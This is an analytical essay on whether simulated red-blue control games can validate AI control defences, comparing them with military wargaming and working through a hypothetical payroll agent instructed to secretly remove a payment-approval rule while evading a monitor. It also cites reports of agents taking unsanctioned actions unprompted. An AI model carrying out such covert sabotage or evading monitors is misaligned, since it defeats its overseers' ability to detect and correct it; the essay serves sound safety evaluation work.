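# How much simulated red-blue games can tell us about real AI control defences

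## What a red-blue control game is and what it would mean for one to be valid

AI control means safeguards designed to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if that system is trying to cause it. It differs from alignment, the attempt to train AI systems not to try to cause harm, though a company can do both. Control matters most for AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own by running commands and editing files. Much of control is monitoring, in which a second AI model or a person reads what the agent did, sometimes along with the reasoning it wrote while working, and can stop the work or send it for inspection. Other safeguards withhold information from the agent or tighten ordinary computer security. In *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Soto says that all these safeguards raise the level of ability an AI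 system would need to cause the harm.

A company that relies on such safeguards cannot wait for a real attack to find out whether they work, because some failures are permanent. Soto notes that once a model has copied its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to an outside machine, the company cannot undo it. The company also cannot run a hostile agent on its live systems, because, as Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) write in *Simulated Control Evaluations*, that risks causing the harm the test is meant to measure.

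There is also little natural misbehaviour to test on. Souly, Kirk and colleagues put four leading models to work as coding assistants in a mock AI lab and found no confirmed case of sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Kirk, Souly and colleagues then tested four Claude models (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*), and a research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026*, reports that they found no unprompted sabotage. Later in 2026, however, some agents did misbehave. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations without being specifically prompted to. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. So today's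 models do sometimes attack unprompted, but not often or predictably enough to test a defence on. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluator METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, which is little evidence for judging how one company's defence would hold against one model.

Testers therefore stage the attack in a control game, a test of safeguards in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends under set rules. An adjudicator (a person, a program or a model) decides what happened and whether an attack succeeded. The sponsor is the organisation that commissions the game and uses its result. In Soto's account, the blue team first writes down its defence, the red team then prompts or trains an AI model to play the saboteur, and the two sides compete in a simulation of the real workplace. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all reported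 tests of this kind in recent safety documents for new models, according to *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026).

### One game from start to finish

Suppose a firm (the sponsor) wants an AI agent to maintain its payroll software. It wants to know whether its safeguards would stop an agent that had turned against it.

The blue team's defence is a monitor, a second AI model that reads the full record of each finished job and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. A human reviewer has time to look at one job in twenty. The blue team runs the monitor over 1,000 honest jobs and sets the threshold so that 50 of them, or 5%, would go to the reviewer.

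The red team takes the same AI model that the firm plans to use and gives it a main task and a side task. The main task is an ordinary request to update how the software calculates holiday pay. The harmful side task is to remove the rule that a second person must approve any large payment, and to keep this secret. The model then works on an isolated machine, using a copy of the payroll system with invented employees. Before the record of this work goes to the monitor, the game's software replaces the red team's instruction with only the holiday pay request, since a real saboteur would not reveal its instructions.

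The red team makes 200 attempts. After each one, a short program tries to send a large payment with a single approval. In 144 runs the payment goes through, and the program records the side task as a success. In six more the payment fails, but only because the agent has broken the payroll software so badly that it can't make any payments. A human referee reads the code, sees that the approval rule is gone, and counts these six as successes too, because under the game's written rules the side task counts whether or not the main task works, which brings the total to 150.

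The monitor flagged 141 of those 150 and missed nine. The rules assume that the reviewer recognises every attack the monitor flags, so the red team succeeds in nine of its 200 attempts. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the adjudicator counts as successful, is therefore 4.5%. The monitor's miss rate is nine out of 150, or 6%.

### How far this is a wargame

The terms red and blue and the role of referee come from military wargaming, where Blue is the friendly side, Red is the enemy, and White is the group of controllers that runs the game. Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) defined a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that runs without actual military forces, and in which events affect and depend on "the decisions made by players representing the opposing sides". *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) and *The Epistemology of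 War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) work from that definition.

The payroll game has opposing sides and an artificial conflict, but its blue team makes one decision, the threshold, and then has nothing left to do. Perla's definition implies more traffic than that. Cooper Stickland, Michelfeit and colleagues, in *Async Control*, come closer to it: their red and blue teams played several rounds, both improved as they went, and there was a separate green team. (Soto uses that name for an impartial arbiter who settles such matters as what each side may do.)

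A wargame uses no real forces, but much of a control game may be real. The payroll software is a working copy, and the monitor is the one the firm intends to switch on. Griffin and colleagues likewise tested a monitor that OpenAI had once used in production. Rubel points out that when staff officers in a wargame pass orders over a network, the command and control is real, so analysts can treat data about it much like experimental data, though the simulated battle needs different handling. By the same reasoning, the monitor's score for a given record is a real measurement, even though the record came from a simulated situation. A game can also simulate the computer system itself. Olmo and colleagues have a language model make up the system's responses, so no attack ever executes.

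The players also differ. Weuve and colleagues define a player as a human decisionmaker, and they quote Perla as saying that without human players "there may be a model, but there is no game". In the payroll game, people choose the defence and write the instruction, but AI models make the moves. By the military standard, that is very little human play for 200 computer runs. This is not obviously a weakness, since a control game, unlike a wargame, is about an AI agent's actions rather than commanders' decisions.

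Rubel observes that most wargames are played only once, so an unlikely run of dice can decide the outcome. Olmo and colleagues, by contrast, paired ordinary tasks with harmful ones in 1,000 combinations and ran each attack four times, twice for real in a test environment and twice in simulation. Repetition on that scale keeps luck from deciding the result, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the design, because the flaw is present in every run.

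### Where a game can go wrong

*Wargame Pathologies* grew out of a long discussion between CNA, a research organisation working for the US Navy, and the Naval War College about how professional wargames fail. The participants started with failures they remembered and compiled a list of 21. They then decided that the list lacked a theoretical basis, so they instead examined each element of a game and asked what could fail in it. They define health narrowly, as a game meeting its objectives, and a pathology as the reason a game does not meet them. They acknowledge that the approach is not strictly scientific. A designer can use it to see where a game might fail, but not to estimate how common each failure is.

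Their ten elements carry over to control games with little forcing.

| Element | Counterpart in a control game | A failure to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | What the sponsor wants to learn about the defence | No game could settle the matter, or the design fixes the outcome in advance |
| Scenario | The agent's job, its access and the harmful side task | The attacker lacks options that it would really have |
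| Database | Files, accounts and records in the test system | Wrong or missing information |
| Models | Anything that calculates a consequence instead of letting it happen | Someone built it for another purpose, and its assumptions no longer hold |
| Rules and procedures | Permitted moves, order of play, definition of success | A situation comes up that the rules do not cover |
| Infrastructure | Machines and networks that stand in for the firm's own | The stand-in behaves unlike the original |
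| Participants | Both teams and their AI models, the adjudicator, any observers | Players are unqualified, bored or cheating; controllers have too many other duties |
| Analysis | The step from run records to a finding | Someone declares that the game "validated" the defence |
| Culture and environment | The habits of the company and the research field | Players avoid moves that their colleagues would frown on |
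| Audience | Managers, regulators and the public | Players hold back because of who will read the report |

"Models" here is used in the older sense of lookup tables and formulas, such as those that convert a missile salvo into a number of sunk ships. Weuve and colleagues deliberately left the sponsor out of the participants because they thought the problems sponsors cause belonged under objectives and audience. The adjudicator is one of the controllers, and disputes over umpires have a long enough history to need separate treatment.

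The row on participants fits a party game described in Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*. At ControlConf, a conference on AI control in Berkeley, each guest had secret side tasks and also earned points for catching other people's. The journalist got round the rules by using people who were not playing. Later in the evening, many players lost interest and told each other their tasks openly. One of the leaders completed ten side tasks without being caught, largely by carrying on after the monitors had lost patience. Nobody presented the game as research, and tired human reviewers are a real problem for AI companies, but that score reflects the players' fatigue late in the evening more than the difficulty of catching a schemer.

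### Artifacts, construct validity and external validity

Wargamers would call that score a game artifact, meaning a result of how the game was built or run rather than of what it represents. Rubel's examples are an umpire who reads the wrong weapons table and a faulty display that puts a Red unit in the wrong place.

In the payroll game, the most likely artifact comes from the wording of the red team's instruction. It contains the phrase "side task", which the agent repeats in its notes. The monitor has seen only the request about holiday pay, so it flags the job because the notes mention a side task that isn't in that request. Some of the 141 catches would then depend on the red team's wording. Griffin and colleagues saw this happen in their own tests. They also saw a monitor clear an agent because the agent seemed to have imagined an instruction and made an honest mistake. Artifacts can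 therefore make either the defence or the attack look stronger than it is.

The blue team might reply that a real saboteur could also blurt out its plans. The military version of this excuse attributes every glitch in a game to the fog of war. Rubel answers that nobody may assume a game contains a piece of reality unless the designers are known to have provided for it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Suppose the firm reports that a hostile agent would get past its safeguards 4.5% of the time. Griffin and colleagues define the quantity that someone judging a monitor wants as the probability that, if this agent were deployed, the monitor would fail to flag the record containing its first dangerous action. The payroll game measured how often one red team, with one instruction, beat the defence. The two quantities can differ greatly. With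 the monitor and the tasks held fixed, Griffin and colleagues found miss rates from 0.2% to 23.0%, depending on how the red team had produced its attacks. Their red team had little success for several weeks, and an evaluation that used only its two older methods would have reported a miss rate of 0.5% at most. The agent was weaker than the monitor, which is unusual in practice, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the spread still makes it hard to treat any one of them as a property of the monitor.

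External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. The 4.5% could be accurate for payroll work and still be wrong for the customer database, where the agent has different tools and could break different things. Olmo and colleagues measured this kind of gap by using attacks in one test environment to predict how safe five monitors would be in another. The root mean squared error (roughly, the typical miss) was 10.1 percentage points. Simulations built from the second environment's own tasks and code reduced it to 3.6 points. Both environments were test beds, however, and the gap between a test bed and a working company could be larger. Averages can also hide large errors. Attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time when run for real and an estimated 25.4% in simulation, but the typical systematic error for individual pairs of tasks was about 19 points.

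Perla's definition of a valid game combines these ideas. A game is valid to the extent that its process and results represent real problems and not "artificial ones generated only by the gaming environment". Separating the ideas is useful because they put different limits on what the firm can claim. If a check finds that the nine misses are not artifacts of the game, they show that the monitor can overlook a missing approval rule, and the blue team can read the nine records and try to fix that weakness. This is playtesting, and the team can do it without an accurate miss rate. Prediction requires an accurate rate and an explanation of why these staged attacks are informative about an agent that nobody has instructed to attack. Griffin and colleagues call such an explanation a legitimacy argument, and say that evaluators rarely make one explicitly.

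## Testing a defence for flaws versus predicting how it will perform

Military analysts have disagreed since at least 1964 about whether a game can support a prediction like the payroll firm's 4.5%.

### Indicative knowledge

Rubel considers knowledge valid to the extent that it helps someone solve real-world problems. Such knowledge must be weakly predictive, because a commander who understands what tends to cause what will choose better than one who is guessing. But thousands of small accidents also shape a war, so even the right decision can end in defeat, and Rubel concludes that a wargame "can never be truly predictive". He calls what a game produces "indicative". At best, it shows what might happen in a situation and which causes might lead to which effects, and people must then judge whether those causes operate outside the game.

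The point about accidents matters less for AI control. Wars are few, and a stray event can decide one, but a monitor at an AI company may read many thousands of jobs, so luck largely evens out. Rubel's other reason for doubt is that people understand war too poorly to put all of it into a game. To explain this, he borrows a scale from John Hanley, whose 1991 dissertation sorted problems by how much about them is indeterminate. The payroll game contains an example of each of Hanley's five grades.

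| Grade of indeterminacy | What is uncertain | Example in the payroll game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing that engineering cannot settle | Whether the software accepts a large payment with one approval |
| Statistical | The starting conditions, though their statistics are known | Which honest jobs arrive on a given day |
| Stochastic | The result of an action, which varies by chance | The same agent with the same instruction slips past the monitor in one run and not in the next |
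| Strategic | The independent choices of two or more players | The red team's attack and the blue team's threshold |
| Structural | Elements so poorly understood that the other grades cannot describe the problem | What a hostile agent would want, and which attacks it would think of |

The control game is a strategic problem with some chance mixed in, and the 200 attempts average out much of the chance. The sponsor's question is structural because it concerns a hostile agent that nobody has encountered. Hanley regards wargaming as a loosely structured tool that suits loosely structured problems. The control game is a tightly structured tool, with fixed rules and a program for a referee, but the firm is using it on a loosely structured problem. The 4.5% figure therefore owes its precision to the game's structure and doesn't show that the sponsor's question can be answered that precisely.

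Some of what people learn from a game needs no such caution. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help. That requirement came from federal rules, so it also applied outside the game. Similarly, if the blue team in a control game discovers during setup that the monitor never receives the records of overnight jobs, the firm has a real problem, however unrealistic the red team is.

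### Games as tests of a hypothesis

*Wargames & the Scientific Method* (Murphy, 2017), a paper for the US Air War College, argues that wargames can test hypotheses, though many wargamers think they are good only for generating them. Rubel had warned that games with different aims and designs do not add up to one body of data, and that players do things in a game that they would not do in a war. Murphy replies that political scientists test theories on case studies that differ in period, culture and participants, and that psychologists learn from experiments despite similar doubts about how participants behave. He also thinks the critics demand too much, since even in a laboratory a statistical test provides evidence to weigh alongside other evidence rather than proof.

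Control games suit Murphy's argument better than wargames do. A firm can run the same game twice, once with a monitor that sees the agent's written reasoning and once with a monitor that doesn't, and change nothing else. This fairly tests whether the reasoning helps the monitor against this kind of attack. Rubel's worry about players remains, since the agent attacks only because someone told it to. Murphy is right that every result is evidence, but he doesn't say how to weigh it. If a red team would fail against good and bad defences alike, its failure is no evidence that a defence is good.

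Yuna Huh Wong, a wargame researcher, takes a stricter view in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016). She argues that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because it has too many variables to isolate a cause and cannot include every important real-world factor. She adds that the same players may get a different result next time for reasons that are hard to trace. This is less of a problem for a game that runs 200 times. In her view, a game can help disprove a theory if a plausible scenario and a believable chain of events lead to a result that contradicts it. How much that result counts against the theory depends on the game's mechanics and on how well people play.

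Wong and Murphy disagree less than they seem to, because what red-blue games can show depends on the hypothesis. "This defence stops hostile agents" is a claim about every possible attack, so one sound counterexample refutes it and no number of failed attacks can establish it. Repeated games can gradually support a comparative claim, such as "The monitor catches more of these attacks when it sees the reasoning".

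The 1964 dispute was about crisis games, in which players acted out confrontations such as those between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) republished the argument, which the three had carried on in drafts circulated inside RAND, an American research organisation. A Horse of Peas' blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) covers the history, and another post on the same blog (A Horse of Peas, 2007) summarises and quotes the arguments.

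Robert Levine feared that acting out one plausible scenario would make it seem probable, because it becomes more vivid than the scenarios nobody played. He also objected to "ersatz history" and "ersatz people", meaning invented situations and players who were unlike the people they stood in for. He expected that someone would read a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if it could be read that way. All three concerns apply to the payroll firm. Its managers have nine vivid records of one kind of attack, the saboteur was ersatz, and 4.5% on a summary page looks like a forecast.

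Thomas Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, defended games on other grounds. He said a game needs at least two "separate decision centers", neither of which fully knows what the other is planning. He thought this produces misunderstanding, dares and intimidation that no single person or team can produce alone. He compared it to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't tell how hard the face is to find, because they can't stop seeing it, so they have to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, a blue team that knows of a weak spot in its own defence can't tell how hard it is for others to find.

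William Jones responded to the complaint about ersatz history by proposing scenarios that start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He thought this gave useful scenarios for three or four years ahead, and said he could "think of worse procedures", such as refighting the last war.

Levine and Schelling can both be right, since Levine objects to games as evidence and Schelling defends them for what the interaction brings out. Schelling returned to the subject in a 1987 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist (2020), where he wrote that a person cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". A red team can think of some things that would never occur to the blue team, but it will miss others, and the game's results don't show how many.

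### What a win and a loss each show

Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at CNA, told a panel that "winning is the wrong way to look at wargaming" (*Shall We Play a Game?*, Seapower, 2023). He said a winner has found one potential way to succeed, which works only if every choice turns out the same way again. A loser finds out "how your systems are going to fail" and, even without knowing the cause, can see the consequences and plan for them. Wong, on the same panel, said that in some games "you want them to lose just a little bit". *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016) warns commanders not to equate winning a wargame with having run a successful one, and not to treat either as validation of the plan.

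In a control game, one attack that gets through proves that the defence has a flaw, provided that the setting is realistic and the referee's ruling is correct. The flaw might exist only in the game if the agent read the monitor's threshold in a file that it could never open at the real firm. And if the referee's program recorded a payment that the software had refused, the attack never succeeded. Sepinsky's "going to fail" is also a little strong for AI control, because a sound attack shows only that the defence can fail in this way. How often it will fail depends partly on how often an agent tries.

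If the blue team catches every attack, it has learned that these attackers failed, but others might succeed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome, and that red-teaming may miss important classes of risk.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this asymmetry and shows where it no longer holds. The paper covers tests in which a model either produces a harmful output or doesn't, but the same reasoning applies to a defence that an attack either beats or doesn't. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the risk is high divided by its probability if the risk is low. Multiplying the prior odds of high risk by this ratio gives the updated odds.

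When the question is whether a failure is possible at all, the asymmetry between finding a failure and finding none is as large as Sepinsky suggests. If the test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the failure is possible by about 100. If the failure is rare, a clean record barely changes those odds, because the test would probably have found nothing whether or not the failure was possible.

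When estimating a failure rate, by contrast, a string of wins can be substantial evidence. Kaur considers using 520 independent trials to compare failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If the defence wins all of them, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. If the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record raises those odds by a factor of only 1.3.

Kaur also reports that at the 1% rate a clean record carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, 520 trials should produce about five failures, so seeing just one suggests that the rate is lower, as Kaur notes in general terms. A single failure in several hundred trials can therefore be reassuring about how often a flaw causes failures, even though it proves that the flaw exists.

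These calculations need independent trials, which Kaur defines strictly. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial. A second would need a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. The payroll game's 200 attempts are separate runs, but they share one red team and one instruction. They provide a good deal of evidence about how that attack performs, but only one example of what red teams might come up with.

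A single campaign can still be informative if the red team succeeds much more often against weak defences than against strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low, so one failed campaign cuts the odds of high risk to a ninth of what they were. If the success rates are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign cuts the odds only to two-thirds. The attack success rate alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

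Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, to measure how often a procedure succeeds when the risk is high. A control game could do something similar by planting a flaw in a defence without telling the red team. If the red team finds the flaw in only one campaign out of ten, its failure to beat the firm's own defence is weak evidence that the defence is sound. A high detection rate would be only somewhat encouraging, because the firm's own defence may have flaws that nobody has thought of, unlike the planted one.

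### From the game's figure to the worst case

Let *S* be the set of all strategies open to a real attacker, and let *h(s)* be the chance that strategy *s* causes the harm when an attacker uses it against the live system. A firm that wants to know how badly its defence could fail needs the real worst case, *h(S)*, which is the highest value of *h(s)* over all of *S*.

A forecast of how often harm will happen would have to weight each strategy by the chance that an agent chooses it, and allow for the chance that no agent attacks at all. Nobody knows those weights for a hostile agent. A worst-case evaluation doesn't need them, but it gives a pessimistic estimate rather than a forecast.

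The red team tries a smaller set of strategies, *T*. Three more quantities lie between the truth and the published figure:

- *g(s)* is the chance that *s* causes the harm in the game's setting.
- *a(s)* is the chance that the adjudicator counts an attempt with *s* as a success.
- *r* is the figure that the game reports, here the highest success rate that any strategy in *T* achieved in the actual runs.

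Writing *h(T)*, *g(T)* and *a(T)* for the highest values over the strategies tried, the shortfall splits into four parts:

*h(S) − r = [h(S) − h(T)] + [h(T) − g(T)] + [g(T) − a(T)] + [a(T) − r]*

From left to right, the brackets are the search gap, the setting gap, the adjudication error and the sampling error. The split is exact because the middle terms cancel. If a real attacker could use every strategy the red team tried, the search gap is never negative, because adding strategies cannot lower the maximum. The other three can be positive or negative. A game that reports the average over its strategies instead of the best one usually starts from an even lower figure.

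Suppose a firm's red team tries three strategies 200 times each, and the best one succeeds 10 times, for a measured success rate of 5%. A fourth strategy that nobody thought of would succeed 30% of the time. In this invented case, we know all the true values, and the same strategy is the best of the three at every stage.

| Quantity | Value | Difference from the next row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best strategy of all, against the live system | 30% | Search gap: +26 points |
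| Best strategy tried, against the live system | 4% | Setting gap: −3 points |
| Best strategy tried, in the game's setting | 7% | Adjudication error: +1 point |
| The same strategy, as the adjudicator would rule over endless attempts | 6% | Sampling error: +1 point |
| The same strategy, as recorded in 200 attempts | 5% | |

The setting gap is negative because the live system has a limit on large payments that the copy lacks, so the attack works better in the game than it would at the firm. The four parts add up to 25 percentage points, the full difference between 5% and 30%.

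If the firm then improves the game by running far more attempts, the figure settles at 6%. A better adjudicator raises it to 7%, and a perfect copy of the live system lowers it to 4%. The game is now accurate and realistic, but its result is further from the worst case than the one the firm started with. Only a wider search would find the remaining 26 points. A confidence bound would not have helped, because it covers only sampling error.

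Real experiments have found gaps like this. If Griffin and colleagues had stopped at their two older attack methods, they would have left a search gap of at least 22.5 points, and nobody knows what further searching would have found. The error that Olmo and colleagues measured between two test environments is closer to a setting gap.

However many tests come back clean, they cannot put an upper limit on these gaps by themselves. In Kaur's short proof, harm occurs only in cases that the test almost never includes but that make up nearly all of real use. A clean test is then the expected result, even though the real harm rate is close to 100%. To rule this out, the tester needs an assumption that links test cases to real ones, and has to defend it separately.

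Playtesters can be less careful about this, and they can search in ways that would spoil a prediction. They can show the red team the monitor's instructions, give it months, or let it start from a half-finished attack. Some of the resulting attacks may be beyond any real attacker, in which case the search gap can turn negative and the game overstates the danger. The blue team still gets a list of possible weaknesses to check. Rubel similarly recommends combining the lessons of several wargames into a fuller picture, without attaching significance to how many times something happened.

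Fixing the monitor also makes the measured success rate less useful as a prediction. If the payroll firm adjusts its monitor until it catches all nine missed attacks and then replays the same 200 attempts, the success rate may drop from 4.5% to zero. The worst case may still be unchanged if an attacker has another strategy that works equally well. The firm has fixed a real flaw, but it needs to test the monitor on new attacks before it can quote a new rate.

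### Ranking two defences

Often a firm only has to choose between two defences. It might hope that a game can rank them even if the percentages are wrong, because the errors should cancel when both face the same red team, setting and adjudicator.

The errors don't have to cancel completely. Suppose defence A scores 5% and defence B scores 12%. A has the lower worst case as long as its total gap exceeds B's by less than 7 points. Both scores could be 20 points too low and the ranking would still be correct. Ranking defences therefore requires less accuracy than predicting their absolute performance, but the errors must still be similar for both.

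Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The underlying quantities must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. Their main examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. One published comparison reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the older one had a single response. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A firm would make the same mistake if it gave the red team many tries per task against B and one against A.

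The adjudicator can also favour one side. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured success rate as the true success rate times the share of real successes that the judge recognises, plus the true failure rate times the share of real failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attackers beat each of two systems exactly half the time, but the measured rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other. The rates differ even though the judge is right on 80% of the cases from each system, because it makes a different mix of mistakes on each. A firm can deal with this by checking the adjudicator's rulings separately for each defence, and it can deal with unequal numbers of tries by counting attempts in the same way for each.

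The search gap is harder to equalise. In the next invented case, the red team tries two attacks and misses a third.

| Attack | Success against A | Success against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, tried | 5% | 12% |
| Second, tried | 3% | 10% |
| Third, untried | 30% | 15% |
| Worst case | 30% | 15% |

A beats B by 7 points on both attacks in the game, so A is the better choice if real attackers use only those two. But an adaptive attacker, one that looks for whatever works against the defence it faces, will use the third attack, and then A is twice as bad as B. More runs of the first two attacks would only make the firm more confident in A, even though B is better against an adaptive attacker.

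This reversal is most likely when the blue team built A after studying the first two attacks. A is then tuned to those attacks, just as the repaired payroll monitor was, and B looks worse partly because nobody tuned it. Replaying old attacks against a new defence makes this mistake more likely. The comparison is fairer if the red team runs a new campaign against each finished defence, with equal time and equal knowledge of how it works. Even then, the lead has to be larger than any plausible difference between what the two searches missed, and the firm can judge that difference only from how much new campaigns continue to find.

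The ranking holds against every attacker in one special case. If A flags every job that B flags and some others, and a reviewer acts on every flag, then no strategy can do better against A than against B. The firm can establish this from the design, without running a game. But the payroll firm's reviewer has time to read only one job in twenty, so they might spend that time on A's extra flags and leave unread an attack they would have read under B.

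## Setting and rules: which parts of the game must be realistic

In the worst-case example, the game left out just one feature of the firm, its limit on large payments, and this made an attack work better in the game than it would have at the firm. The firm could try to avoid such gaps by copying everything it has into the game, but military gamers have tried adding detail for decades, and it often doesn't help.

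### Detail in the wrong place

Rubel gives an example from the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000. The players had networked computers and analysis tools, and the scenario put them on the brink of a war in which Blue would take catastrophic casualties unless it acted fast. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick, aggressive decisions. This let the commanders below them strike first and win decisively. The verdict afterwards was that fast, networked command was very valuable. Rubel thinks the game could not support that verdict, because the leadership was so unrealistic. Slower leaders might have held the commanders back until their speed no longer mattered, and better computers would not have exposed the problem.

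Rubel's rule is that a game should have as much fidelity (closeness to reality) as possible, but should leave out anything that has no clear relation to its purpose and might mask what people could learn from it. Chess and Go, which keep only the essence of conflict, are at the bottom of his scale of fidelity, and highly detailed simulations are at the top. Most useful games are in between. He thinks the confusion from excess detail is at least as damaging as leaving out something significant.

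Whether a detail masks anything depends on the question the game is meant to answer. Suppose the payroll firm's real test server crashes often, and the copy does too. The records fill up with error messages, the monitor flags many of them, and the blue team can't tell whether a flag marks an attack or a crash. The firm should remove the crashes if it wants to know whether the monitor recognises a missing approval rule, but keep them if it wants to know how many alarms to expect in an ordinary week.

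Medical trainers have reached a similar view. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety in healthcare* (2020) gives the example of chicken breast, which looks nothing like a patient but has the right physical properties for practising ultrasound-guided access to blood vessels. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* (2022) cites a systematic review that found only a small, statistically non-significant gain in clinical performance from higher-fidelity simulation, at greater cost. Both papers are about teaching, though, and a simulator can teach a skill well without measuring it accurately.

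### The wargamer's trilemma

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes three aims that conflict with each other: analytical utility (how well the game isolates and measures what the researcher is studying), contextual realism (how faithfully it follows the real world) and player engagement (how immersed and focused the players are). The paper calls this the "wargamer's trilemma", using the word loosely, since a designer can have some of each.

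Realism, player engagement and clear data can each conflict with the others. Realistic complexity makes causes harder to separate, but removing it may also remove whatever drives people's decisions in real life. Realism can also bore players. Someone playing a country's leader, for example, will lose patience if she must also choose her soldiers' rations. The simplest game gives the cleanest data but may leave players with no reason to care, and every option added to keep them interested raises the number of plays needed for a statistically significant result.

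According to Reddie and colleagues, existing games balance the three aims differently. The International Crisis War Game uses invented countries and a scripted adversary, so every team faces the same opponent. This helps analysis, but nothing a team does in the first round changes the second. In Island Intercept, live players represent the United States and China and must respond to each other's moves, though they may act out caricatures of the two governments.

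Simplifying a game doesn't always remove its real-world context. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation between fictional countries, players treated the large nation at the top of the map as Russia, although the map didn't label it that way. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes how Sandia National Laboratories turned the board game into an online one. The online game had fixed rules that needed no adjudicator to interpret moves, so Sandia could record many sessions and compare conditions statistically. However, players were less attentive than people at an in-person event. Players also waited for opponents who never came, and a computer-controlled player could replace anyone who dropped out.

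The trilemma only partly applies to control games, because AI agents make most of the moves and boredom doesn't limit how many jobs they can do. But making a game more realistic can still make it harder to analyse.

### The case for more technology

Some wargamers hope computers can provide both more realism and more data. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, announced a wargaming lab in which AI agents act as advisers and enemy leaders. One of its project leads expects to run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days" and look for patterns. Another tool in the lab turns players' instructions into physics-based simulations, so analysts can repeat a game and trace its results.

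*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that designers tend to build only one scenario because an analytical wargame typically costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and that they tend to choose the worst terrain and the scariest enemy. If China begins fully mobilised and the United States begins out of position, China always wins. With generative AI, designers could cheaply write many starting conditions and see how the results change.

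In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar of the Naval War College's War Gaming Department reply that more technology does not necessarily make a game more rigorous. They argue that people can question a human adjudicator's reasoning for ruling that a carrier survived a missile salvo, but they often accept a model's ruling because it looks precise. The model's assumptions about untested weapons and enemy behaviour may be buried in its code, and they compound over thousands of simulated platforms. Players may then start trying to "beat the machine" instead of the enemy.

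Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who did this in a computerised training game called NAVTAG. He kept his radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, because he knew the switch meant missiles were coming. He then turned the radars on and shot the missiles down, but this skill would be worthless at sea. A blue team could make the same mistake without noticing if, for example, all the attacks in its game came in unusually short jobs and it tuned its monitor on those.

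The two camps agree on more than the article's title suggests. Compton and colleagues welcome models for questions that are mostly about physics, such as which sensors can see which ships, and for calculating the odds of common engagements before play begins. Much of a control game is at least as reliable as those models, because its software, such as the payroll system, actually runs. The warning about false precision applies where a model supplies the behaviour of a participant, such as the hostile agent or the human reviewer. CSIS is right that relying on a single scenario is a weakness, even if it is run 200 times. But a hundred scenarios written by one language model may all leave out the same thing.

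### Would it change who wins?

A feature of the game must match reality if changing it would change who wins. This follows from the setting gap, *h(T) − g(T)*, which is the difference between how well the red team's attacks work outside the game and inside it. A feature that leaves every attack's chance of success unchanged cannot add to that gap. The employees' names can therefore probably be invented, unless they help the agent notice that the setting is artificial. The limit on large payments must be realistic because changing it would change some attacks' chance of success.

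Which features of the game must be realistic depends on how the firm will use the result. If the firm is looking for flaws, a feature matters when it determines whether an attack works. If the firm is ranking two monitors, a feature matters when it hurts one more than the other. If the firm wants to quote a rate, any feature that changes the rate matters.

Testers can often measure whether a feature of the game affects the results. Reddie and colleagues describe a game in which Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano gave each of more than 250 players one of four briefing packets. The packets varied whether a cyberattack set off the crisis and whether the player could respond with one, and the researchers measured whether players escalated. A control team can likewise run its attacks with and without a feature and compare the success rates. However, with 200 attempts in each version and success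 rates near 5%, chance could produce a difference of about four percentage points.

The check also covers only the attacks somebody tried. An attack nobody has thought of might depend on a feature that looked irrelevant, and two features might matter only in combination. Passing the check is a reason to spend less effort on a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant.

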